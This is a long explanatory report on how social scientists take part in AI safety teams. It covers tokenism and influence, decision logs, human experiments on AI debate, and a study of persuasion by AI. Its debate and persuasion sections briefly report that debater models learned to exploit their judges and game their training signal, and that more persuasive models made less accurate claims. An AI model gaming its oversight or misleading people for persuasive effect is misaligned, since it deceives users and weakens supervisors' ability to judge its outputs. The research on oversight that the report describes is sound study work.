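# Social Scientists on AI Safety Teams: When Mixed Teams Have Influence and When They Are for Show

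## Who works on AI safety and what social scientists do there

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. The harm can range from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a very capable system acting against the wishes of the people who built it. An AI safety team is a group whose job is to do this work within a company, government body or non-profit organisation.

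Some members of an AI safety team train models, building the examples, feedback and procedures that steer them towards honest and harmless answers. Others test models for dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour that everyday use might not reveal. Still others study how models affect people, for instance their jobs, habits and beliefs. Organisations divide this work differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an Alignment team both trains and tests models, and other teams study the effects on people.

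Most people who work on AI safety are technical researchers, who build, train, test or analyse AI models. A smaller number are social scientists, such as psychologists, economists, sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists, who are trained to study people and institutions. Philosophers and lawyers also work on safety teams but belong to neither group.

A company can easily announce that it has hired social scientists, but outsiders can't easily tell what difference the hiring made. Social scientists have influence when what they find or say changes a decision. Having them on staff or consulting them is tokenism if no decision depends on them.

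### The 2019 argument

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Nobody can write down human values as a precise set of rules, they argue, so developers ask people many questions about which of two answers or actions is better and train a model on the replies. Irving and Askell expected the replies to have many flaws, because people judge quickly and with bias, lack the knowledge that some questions require, and can't think for long enough about others. Even if the machine learning worked perfectly, the model could learn these people's mistakes.

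Irving and Askell held that only experiments on people could establish how serious those mistakes are and which ways of asking reduce them. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Debate could help a good enough judge reach correct answers they could not reach unaided, but a weak judge would reward whichever system was better at exploiting human bias. Irving and Askell did not know whether most people would judge well enough, and they proposed finding out through experiments in which people played the roles of the AI systems.

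"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argues that training in machine learning does not prepare people to run controlled experiments on human judgement well. It calls for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields, and warns that a full-scale effort might need tens of thousands of human judges. The argument is narrower than the title. It makes a good case for hiring people who can design these experiments, but gives an organisation little reason to hire an ethnographer or a sociologist of institutions.

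Irving and Askell acknowledged that human debaters might be poor liars, in which case the honest side would win for a reason that would not apply to an AI. They also acknowledged that training methods would change, but replied, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They wanted people to stand in for machines because the machines of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language. Today's can, though in 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that current models still lose accuracy after a few turns of argument. The doubt about human judges applies whether or not machines can debate.

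In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was recruiting full-time social scientists for these experiments. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people over physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so tangled that neither debater could find the flaw. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes going on to lead a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then joining the British government's AI institute. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

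Askell, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic and became its head of personality alignment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of about 20,000 words, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. The company uses it directly in training, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Both people who made the case for social scientists ended up close to decisions about models, though neither got there as a social scientist.

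### Where social scientists work now

Anthropic has published the fullest public description of a mixed unit, the Anthropic Institute, which it set up in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark. The institute combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic described the staff as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, but gave no head counts. Two of the three founding hires it named, Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, are economists. The third, Matt Botvinick, is a neuroscientist who moved from Google DeepMind to Yale Law School before joining the institute, where he leads work on AI and the rule of law.

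The Institute did not take in the Alignment team, so its economists work in a different unit from the one that shapes how Claude behaves. The Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, and its output fits that goal. The Anthropic economics team publishes a regular index of how people use AI at work, and has analysed 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude. Nearly 81,000 users answered a Societal Impacts survey about what they want from AI and what they fear. Anthropic's *Research*, the company's overview of its teams, describes Societal Impacts as "a technical research team", which may indicate the skills it wants in applicants.

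In May 2026 Anthropic published the Institute's research agenda and promised that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" (Anthropic, 2026). Its two examples were the publication of the economic index and analysis of cyber threats that affects how the company releases technology. The Frontier Red Team covers cyber threats, so economists and psychologists contribute little to the second example.

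The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, has more than 100 technical staff by its own count. Its research director, Chris Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a meeting at Stanford in November 2023, where Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind described an attempt to develop rules for a model's behaviour through in-person focus groups. The participants came from four groups that the researchers considered marginalised in the United States, and the resulting rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a similar project, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model. The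 model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. At OpenAI, Hitzig studied the social and economic effects of AI before leaving for Anthropic.

These names show that both companies have employed people to do social research, but not how many people or how much influence their work had. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) judged that until very recently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had focused more on what models can do than on how real users interact with them.

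In 2019, Irving and Askell called for experiments on whether people can supervise AI, but the companies' best-known social research measures use, opinion and economic effect. The supervision question gets more attention in public funding. In August 2025, Irving posted a set of research areas in cognitive science for the UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research. But Bo and colleagues cite the same project as an example of a grant aimed mainly at technical safety.

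### Four placements

An organisation that wants social scientists has to decide where to put them, and four placements cover most of what now exists.

Some social scientists work in a separate team, such as Anthropic's Economic Research, which has its own manager and agenda alongside the technical teams. They can judge each other's work, but the people who train the model may never read it.

An embedded researcher works day to day inside a technical team. The nearest public example is Hitzig, whom Anthropic hired to connect its economics work to model training and development. That describes the job at the time of hiring and doesn't specify how much time Hitzig spends with the people who train the models.

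An outside grantee stays at a university or another organisation and receives money, data or attention from the safety organisation. Through its Economic Futures programme, Anthropic has asked outside researchers for two- to three-page policy briefs with ideas that governments or organisations could adopt within 18 months. It paid the best authors' travel costs and an honorarium for presenting their briefs at symposia. The Institute also runs four-month fellowships with mentoring from its staff, which partly bring outsiders into the organisation.

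Government institutes employ social scientists to study or test models that others built. The UK AI Security Institute is the most important example for this report.

Advisers fit none of these. In April 2025, Anthropic formed a council of economists to guide the research agenda of its economic index (Anthropic, 2025), but council members comment on research that others carry out.

People disagree about whether AI safety research is better done inside AI companies or outside them. Anthropic argues for working inside because only the builders of the most advanced models have access to certain information about them. Bo and colleagues interviewed a policy manager at a non-profit who instead funds student fellowships at universities, which have ethics review and are more neutral. The manager distrusted evidence from companies with a commercial interest in making their models look robust.

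### The split between safety and ethics

Social scientists who join this work also encounter a division between two research communities, "AI safety" and "AI ethics", that both want to prevent harm. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the safety community grew out of philosophical worries about superintelligent machines and human extinction, and turned them into technical problems such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. The ethics community draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science to examine bias, unfairness and lack of accountability in systems already in use. Its members often object that talk of distant catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI harms now. The engineering side complains that a call for justice is hard to turn into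 a change to a model.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other community. That figure overstates the hostility, because it includes narrow technical papers that had no reason to mention the other community as well as papers that deliberately ignored it. Interviews, fieldwork and research done jointly with affected communities are more established on the ethics side, so a safety team that recruits only through its own circles will miss many of the people who are good at them.

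### How little anyone has seen from inside

The best-known study of the safety community's culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined how the community forms and passes on its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the study of existential risk had become one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct, concludes from their work that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. For a newcomer from sociology or economics, trust and reputation could matter as much as the quality of their research.

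Ahmed and colleagues studied a community rather than a workplace. Ahmed has also looked at how alignment researchers experience their work. At the Stanford meeting, Ahmed reported that they disagree about how to measure progress, and a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, presented research in progress on their working practices.

Other interview studies also don't examine the teams themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with safety experts about how they think AI will develop and what could go wrong. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with people, including students and a postdoctoral researcher, who attack language models to find faults.

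Bo and colleagues come closest to examining how the two kinds of researcher relate. They surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey compared how useful people found human-participant studies (research that collects new data from people) and methods such as automated benchmarks. Sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with the people around it, favoured human studies by 0.74 of a point in the baseline case. The margin was 0.32 smaller among technical researchers, who still favoured human studies. The preference for human studies shrank for everyone when the harm lay in the future, which is a large part of what safety teams worry about. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

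Every group wanted to do more human research than it did. On average across all respondents, lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to drop a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another said a computational paper cost under $1,000.

These results deserve moderate trust because the respondents came largely through one conference, about 71% worked in universities, and all the authors do human research themselves. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The survey is decent evidence about attitudes in the field but very weak evidence about what happens inside a company.

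None of these researchers observed a safety team to see whether a social scientist's findings affected its decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the study of the communities themselves to sociologists and anthropologists who do fieldwork. Until someone does that fieldwork inside the companies, most of the evidence about mixed teams has to come from other sciences, where observers have had decades to study them: particle physics, the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, and natural-science laboratories where social scientists worked. Few of those places had a competitor about to release a rival product, which limits how well their lessons apply to AI companies.

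## How to tell influence from tokenism

Social scientists had influence if a decision came out differently because of what they found or said. If no decision did, their role was tokenism. Lessons from a genome programme or a physics laboratory can only help an AI company if the same test works in all three. A decision here means a choice that somebody could have made differently, such as whether to release a model, which users to test it on or which study to pay for. The sociologist Rosabeth Kanter used "token" for a member of a small minority in a group, but tokenism here doesn't depend on numbers, since a lone economist can have influence and a department of thirty can have none.

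The words "found or said" rule out the common case where a project needs social scientists only for their names. In 2008, scientists and engineers at the University of Edinburgh approached Jane Calvert, a social scientist who studies science and technology, because they needed social scientists' names on a grant proposal for a network in synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer. The proposal won funding (Calvert, 2023, *A Place for Science and Technology Studies*). The names may have helped, because the British research councils' call for such networks that year stressed the need to involve social science early (Balmer and Bulpin, 2013, *Left to their own devices*). But any suitably qualified social scientists' names would have helped as much, and nothing yet depended on what these social scientists found or said.

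### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known account of tokenism comes from American city planning in the 1960s. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight ways officials involved poor residents in programmes meant to help them. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and took many of the examples from it.

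The bottom two rungs are manipulation, in which officials use committees to win residents' support, and therapy, in which they treat poverty as a fault in the residents that needs curing. Arnstein did not count either as participation. The next three rungs are tokenism. Officials inform residents of a plan without giving them a way to negotiate, consult them through surveys and hearings without promising to use their opinions, or placate them with a few board seats or an advisory role while keeping "the continued right to decide". Residents gain real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, in which they bargain with officials as joint decision-makers, delegated power, and citizen control.

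The rungs differ in how far residents can determine the final plan. Attendance is a poor measure of this, because officials can fill a hall, change nothing, and then claim to have considered every side. Of the 75 cities in the first round of Model Cities, only about 15 shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had to force the change.

The comparison with a safety team is limited. Residents have a claim to run their neighbourhood because they live in it, but a psychologist has no such claim to run an AI company, so a manager who hires social scientists has no reason to aim for the top of the ladder.

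One of Arnstein's own cases also shows that people can have influence without power. Planners in Denver knew that local shopkeepers overcharged, and concluded that residents needed consumer education. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped consumer education and agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein discusses this case under consultation, where residents have no assurance that officials will listen, yet the plan changed because of what the residents said.

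A safety team can easily end up in the same position. A receptive manager might act on a psychologist's advice for a year and then leave, and the next might ignore it. Anyone judging the team needs to know whether decisions have changed and whether anything would make managers listen when they would rather not. Hiring social scientists is weak evidence of influence. Arnstein noted that officials hired poor people at every rung of the ladder, sometimes to use their skills and sometimes to keep them quiet.

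### Working for, with or against the technical researchers

Social scientists can have different working relationships with technical colleagues. Calvert draws on Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys, who described three of them in 2008 after spending 18 months studying environmental research, ethnographers in IT companies, and projects that joined art with science. In the integrative mode, disciplines merge their approaches. In the service mode, one discipline works for another, supplying what the other lacks. In the antagonistic mode, researchers start by disagreeing with the established discipline's assumptions.

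The service mode differs from tokenism because social scientists working in it can have a great deal of influence. The experiments on human judges that Irving and Askell called for in 2019 were meant to serve machine learning, but a bad enough result could have led researchers to abandon debate as a training method. In a service role, though, somebody else usually chooses the question. A psychologist whose job is to test whether judges pick the honest debater has little chance to ask whether the company should train models this way at all.

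Another danger of the service role, according to Calvert, is that colleagues may assume social scientists are there to help a technology win public acceptance and reach the market. Calvert repeatedly had to correct people who expected bioethics, advice on regulation or public outreach.

In 2009 Calvert and Paul Martin drew a simpler distinction, between social scientists as "contributors" and as "collaborators". Balmer and Bulpin summarise it as a matter of how far social scientists join in making the science and technology, and how far they keep their distance as critical observers. Even a collaborator's closeness to the scientists does not guarantee influence. In 2007 Berkeley's team in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, included a social science undergraduate, Kristin Fuller, who worked as an embedded anthropologist and kept notes on daily life in the laboratory. In the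 end the work went towards intellectual property questions about the team's products.

The next year the organisers added a prize for the social side of a project and made it count towards gold medals. According to Balmer and Bulpin, who spent ten months with the University of Sheffield's 2010 team, most of the resulting work was superficial, and much of it concerned how to brand and package the organism for the public. The Sheffield students interviewed 13 participants and two advisers from seven other institutions, and almost all said they had met no ethical problems and expected none. This was a small study of undergraduates competing for medals. Still, it suggests that a company that requires a social assessment before every launch could get superficial ones, because the rule only ensures that an assessment is written.

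### Four questions

A manager or an outsider can put these questions to any case:

1. Did the advice arrive before the choice was fixed?
2. Who could overrule it, and did they have to give reasons?
3. Would the decision have been the same without it?
4. Could the social scientists publish what they found?

On timing, Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven at which officials presented a finished grant proposal to about 300 residents and called the event participation in planning. They asked for a show of hands on each component, including a health clinic, which one observer thought was "a little like asking who favors motherhood". Carter and Mankad, social scientists in an Australian research programme, make four recommendations in *The Promises and Realities of Integration in Synthetic Biology* (2021). The first is to include social science formally from a project's inception to its end.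 They argue from their own experience, without a comparison group, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Once a team has committed itself, advice can only work by getting the team to reverse, which is difficult. In an AI company, the commitment may come well before the formal sign-off, for instance when managers announce a launch date.

Whether a group can simply be overruled is easier to judge from rules than from attitudes. Philadelphia's officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, got a couple of weeks to review the text, and returned a new section on citizen participation that the city adopted word for word. Residents then held only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but officials could not send a plan to the city council until they had negotiated any disagreement with the residents' organisation.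 The council kept the final veto. A similar rule in a company would leave executives free to decide, but only after they had answered the social scientists' objections.

An answer gives people little influence, though, if they can't evaluate it. In Providence, Black residents asked why the city had proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and only two for theirs. An official replied at length about costs per square foot and available property. Most residents could not follow the explanation, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. A sociologist who hears that a safeguard is "too expensive at inference time" (when the model is running for users) is in the same position, unless they or a colleague they trust can check the claim.

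Publication lets outsiders test an organisation's claims about itself. For example, Anthropic has promised that its Institute will shape the company's decisions, and outsiders can judge that promise only if they can see which decisions changed.

The last question is whether the decision would have been the same without the advice. This restates the definition of influence as a question, and it is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe the decision that would otherwise have been made. The best substitute for observing it is a written record.

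### A worked decision log

The following example is invented. A company asks two psychologists and a sociologist to advise on a chatbot that remembers past conversations. Over a year they make 20 recommendations and the company adopts 12, which is an impressive 60%. But the product team had already planned 9 of the 12 before it heard the advice. That leaves 3, so the advice changed 3 decisions out of 20, or 15%. Four lines from the log might look like this:

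| Recommendation (invented) | Plan before the advice | Outcome | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users delete stored memories | Already planned | Adopted | No |
| Test with people over 70 before launch | Test with staff only | Adopted | Yes |
| Turn memory off by default for under-18s | On for everyone | Rejected: a separate setting would delay launch by a month | No |
| Shorten the consent notice | Keep the long version | Adopted | Yes |

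The log's value depends on the order of its entries. The product lead records and dates the current plan before reading the advice. The social scientists then enter their recommendation, and whoever decides enters the outcome and a reason for each rejection. Every few months, somebody from another department fills in the last column. If people reconstruct the plan afterwards, managers will tend to remember that they had always intended to adopt the good ideas, and advisers will tend to remember every adopted idea as theirs.

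The count also depends on how firm the plans were. If two of the nine planned measures would have been dropped to meet the launch deadline without the psychologists defending them, the count rises to 5 in 20, so the fair summary of this log is "between 3 and 5".

For research, the log should also state in advance which result would change the plan. If nobody can name one, the study is for show. Suppose the team will launch the memory feature unless a study finds that it makes lonely users lonelier. If the study finds no such effect and the launch goes ahead, the plan hasn't changed, so the study had no influence in the strict sense. It still wasn't tokenism, because the decision depended on the result.

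A lack of changes is also weak evidence of tokenism until a team has run a fair number of studies. If each study has a 10% chance of a bad result, and the company acts on every bad result, the chance that three studies in a row change nothing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For 20 studies it is about 12%, which is low enough to make suspicion reasonable.

### How the log can mislead

Engineers who have worked with a psychologist for two years know what the psychologist will object to, and they may drop an idea before anyone writes it down. The log doesn't record this influence, so it looks worse as the working relationship improves. Some of the nine "already planned" measures may also have come from advice given last year. Asking the product lead where each planned item came from helps, but it won't reveal ideas that nobody proposed.

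A log also undercounts influence on how people frame a problem. The Denver case would take up one line, but the residents changed the planners' view of the problem from bad shopping habits to a lack of credit, which affects every later choice. Similarly, an AI company's staff might see very long conversations with a chatbot as a sign of success or of dependence. Whoever persuades them to change their view will affect many decisions that never reach the social scientists. Early drafts and planning documents are better evidence of such shifts than a count of recommendations.

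Easy wins inflate the count of adopted advice. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers wanted small playgrounds most. Arnstein thought the women asked for something small because they might get it, and that they might have answered differently had they known free health insurance was possible. Advisers whose budget depends on their adoption rate will likewise learn to ask for small changes. One remedy is to record the expense and delay each change caused the organisation, so that a reworded notice counts for less than a six-week launch delay.

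Finally, a changed decision may be worse than the original. Arnstein does not report whether Denver's credit institutions helped residents. A company that keeps a log should check after a year how the changed decisions turned out.

### Is influence the right standard for research?

Some social scientists would reject judging influence by a tally of changed decisions. They think a researcher's job is to find out what is true about a technology and the people who make it, including things nobody asked about, and that such a tally rewards whoever stays agreeable. Calvert's experience gives this some support. Calvert had no cause to feel loyal or disloyal to the scientists while observing another field of biology, but began to have those feelings when invited and funded to collaborate. Many of Calvert's colleagues also dislike supplying research on ethical, legal and social implications in the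 form that scientists expect.

The objection holds for research in general. Outside critics can ask questions no employer would fund, and their findings may reach a company years later through a regulator, a court or a newspaper. It would be silly to judge a university sociologist by how many product decisions they changed.

If an organisation puts social scientists on a safety team and says that they make its models safer, it implies that they affect its decisions, and counting the decisions they changed is a fair way to check. If it instead hires them to do independent research, says so openly, and lets them publish whatever they find, their freedom to publish matters more than how many decisions they change. It is hard to defend an arrangement in which managers ignore the findings and also forbid publication, because then nobody inside or outside the organisation can use the work.

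## Choosing the questions that need both kinds of researcher

A team can listen to its social scientists and still gain little if it gives them the wrong questions. Many safety questions don't need them. Whether a model can write a working computer virus, for example, doesn't depend on how people behave, so technical researchers can find out by asking it for one and running the result on an isolated machine.

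Other questions look technical but depend on people. Researchers in explainable AI built tools that show why a model gave a particular answer, assuming that people who saw the reasons would make better decisions. Bo and colleagues point out that later experiments undercut this assumption. Explanations could lead people to rely too much on the model and make worse decisions, a problem that tests on models alone would not have revealed.

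How to supervise AI is a question that needs both kinds of researcher. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued in *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026) that developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing a model at work. They list five weak points: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values conflict, their attention runs out, they are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they can't check work beyond their own expertise. Irving and Summerfield are co-authors, so the paper also makes the case for research that their own institutions do or fund.

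*Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that technical researchers work out how to change a model, while social scientists study how it shifts power in society and what effects it will have in a particular setting. This division of labour suits questions such as whether a photo filter harms teenagers' body image, which a psychologist can study once the filter exists. It works less well when a study has to change the model and measure people in the same experiment. Those questions need both kinds of researcher, and the two with the most evidence are debate and persuasion.

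### The 2019 proposal, step by step

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell set out how to test debate with people in every role:

1. The experimenters choose a question whose answer they know and the judge doesn't. It needs a plausible wrong answer, or the honest side will win too easily.
2. They recruit two debaters who know the subject and tell one to defend the true answer and the other a false one.
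3. The debaters argue under a limit too short for a complete proof. The judge can check only a few facts, such as a sentence that a debater quotes from Wikipedia.
4. The judge, who is not an expert, decides who is telling the truth.
5. The debaters practise, the experimenters keep those who win most often, and the debates start again.

The fifth step makes this a test of debate as a training method. Training would keep pushing a model toward whatever persuades the judge, so the experimenters need to know whether honesty is still the best strategy against an opponent practised at lying.

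Irving and Askell tried informal versions. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and one pixel that each debater revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could ask both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would stumble on that request, but an AI might not.

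In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge in the room misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, about quantum computers, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. But both the topic and the format had changed, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Experimental psychologists routinely separate such causes.

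Irving and Askell ended their paper with seven questions for social scientists. How well do people judge debates without training? Can experimenters pick out the good judges? Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another? Can training improve it? Which kinds of question do people answer best? Would rules about how debaters argue make judging easier? Do groups judge better than individuals?

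### Where the debate experiments stand

The first published results were poor. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates, first with one turn and then with two, did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who had read a text that the judge could not see. Their judges did better with a debate than with a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped human judges, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text and used AI judges, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

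A hidden text is a crude stand-in for superior knowledge, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not use one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people recruited online, on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

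Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage is less certain than it appears, because the debate group started ten points behind and finished only nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, a nine-point gap would occur by chance about one time in four even if the two methods worked equally well.

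Carro and colleagues also have partial answers to two of the seven questions. For groups, pooling votes and giving confident judges more weight worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not help. For picking out good judges, keeping only the most confident answers gave 75% accuracy but discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way for a weaker AI judge to score a stronger model's answers during training. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right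 answers from wrong ones. They also cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, models gamed their training signal less than under a standard method. In the other, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Researchers in late 2026 can therefore train models through debate, but they don't know whether human judges are good enough to rely on. In the best single-judge result from Carro's main test, people chose the false statement about four times in ten. The debaters had not been trained against these judges, so debaters trained to mislead them might succeed more often. The case for more experiments on human judges is stronger now than in 2019, because researchers can now train models this way.

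### One joint study, from question to result

The UK AI Security Institute and researchers at four universities ran a study that needed both kinds of work from the start. Many people feared that AI would sway political opinion because models were growing larger or could tailor arguments to each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* later that year, tested both ideas, along with the effect of training a model specifically to persuade.

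Researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and a version of the model with or without information about them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers compared the groups' final opinions.

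The researchers then used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model rated highest. A team that split the work into a social study followed by a technical one would have struggled to do this, because the social data had to be in a form that could train a model, and the new model had to be tested on people again.

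Across all conditions, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Give the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Train the model with ten times more computing power | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Add the reward model to open-source models | 2.32 |
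| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Personalisation, which many people worry about, mattered least. Models persuaded people by making many factual claims, and those claims were less accurate when the model was more persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI models to extract and check 466,769 claims, then had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 messages by hand. The human and AI accuracy ratings agreed well (r = 0.84).

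A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the first experiment still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The main doubt, which Hackenburg and colleagues raise themselves, is whether the result holds outside a paid survey, since few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. They also suggested that AI could out-argue even elite human persuaders, and a later paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

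The statement of contributions lists tasks and initials but no disciplines. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield conceived the study, and Luke Hewitt joined them to design the experiments. Hackenburg, Hewitt and Sid Black trained the models, while Ed Saunders and Hause Lin hosted them. Hackenburg, Tappin and Hewitt analysed the data. So two of the three people who trained the models also helped design the experiments and analyse the results. Black and Saunders, both at the institute, are each listed under a single technical task. The list doesn't show who won arguments about the design, but it suggests that the study relied on people who could both design experiments and train models.

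Participants took part between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, and the paper appeared in July. That is about seven months, not counting design or approval by three review bodies, at Oxford, at MIT and inside the institute. Hackenburg and colleagues don't give a cost, but if each person took 15 minutes and earned £9 an hour, participants' pay alone would have come to about £173,000.

The study does not yet pass the test of influence, because it shows no decision that changed, but a company could act on its findings. Managers who planned to limit persuasion by hiding personal data from the model would learn that this does little, and that they should monitor a model's accuracy when they train it to be convincing.

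### Why such studies are uncommon

Bo and colleagues asked the 93 researchers in their survey to rate how much various obstacles had held back their research on people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worries about careers and publication averaged about 1. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, against 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers, and a colleague from the social sciences could remove that obstacle.

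Interviewees gave a price of $300,000 for one study with people and under $1,000 for a computational paper, a ratio of more than 300. Each figure came from one person, and the human study involved neuroscience, so the true ratio may be much smaller. Still, a manager who compares projects by papers per dollar will nearly always choose the computational one.

The survey also shows that a team is likely to overlook human studies when a risk is in the future or less serious. Sociotechnical researchers preferred human studies by 0.74 points for a serious, present risk, but this preference was 0.33 points smaller for a future risk and 0.38 smaller for a less serious one. Technical researchers' preference was a further 0.32 points smaller, which leaves them a preference of only 0.09 for human studies of a serious future risk such as human extinction, close to indifference.

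That indifference is partly reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction. But the same risk depends partly on whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, which Carro and colleagues studied with online volunteers. Technical researchers could easily miss questions like that if they set a safety team's agenda alone.

Some interviewees had sound reasons for doubting human studies. They said existing experiments were badly controlled or could not answer their research questions, and noted that companies update models faster than anyone can test them on people. Other doubts came from unfamiliarity, such as one technical researcher's view that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Some students' supervisors discouraged research on people.

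Bo and colleagues want more human research but warn against "human-washing", including participants superficially so that a study looks valid. A company might let 20 of its own staff try a feature for an afternoon, then announce that it had tested the feature with users. This resembles tokenism, except that the people there for show are the participants. Bo and colleagues expect more human-washing if conferences or companies require human studies without teaching researchers how to do them.

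The sample probably overstates how widely researchers agree that human research is valuable, because those who dislike human studies had little reason to volunteer, especially for an interview. Bo and colleagues think the real differences between disciplines are larger than the ones they measured.

### The case for hiring few social scientists

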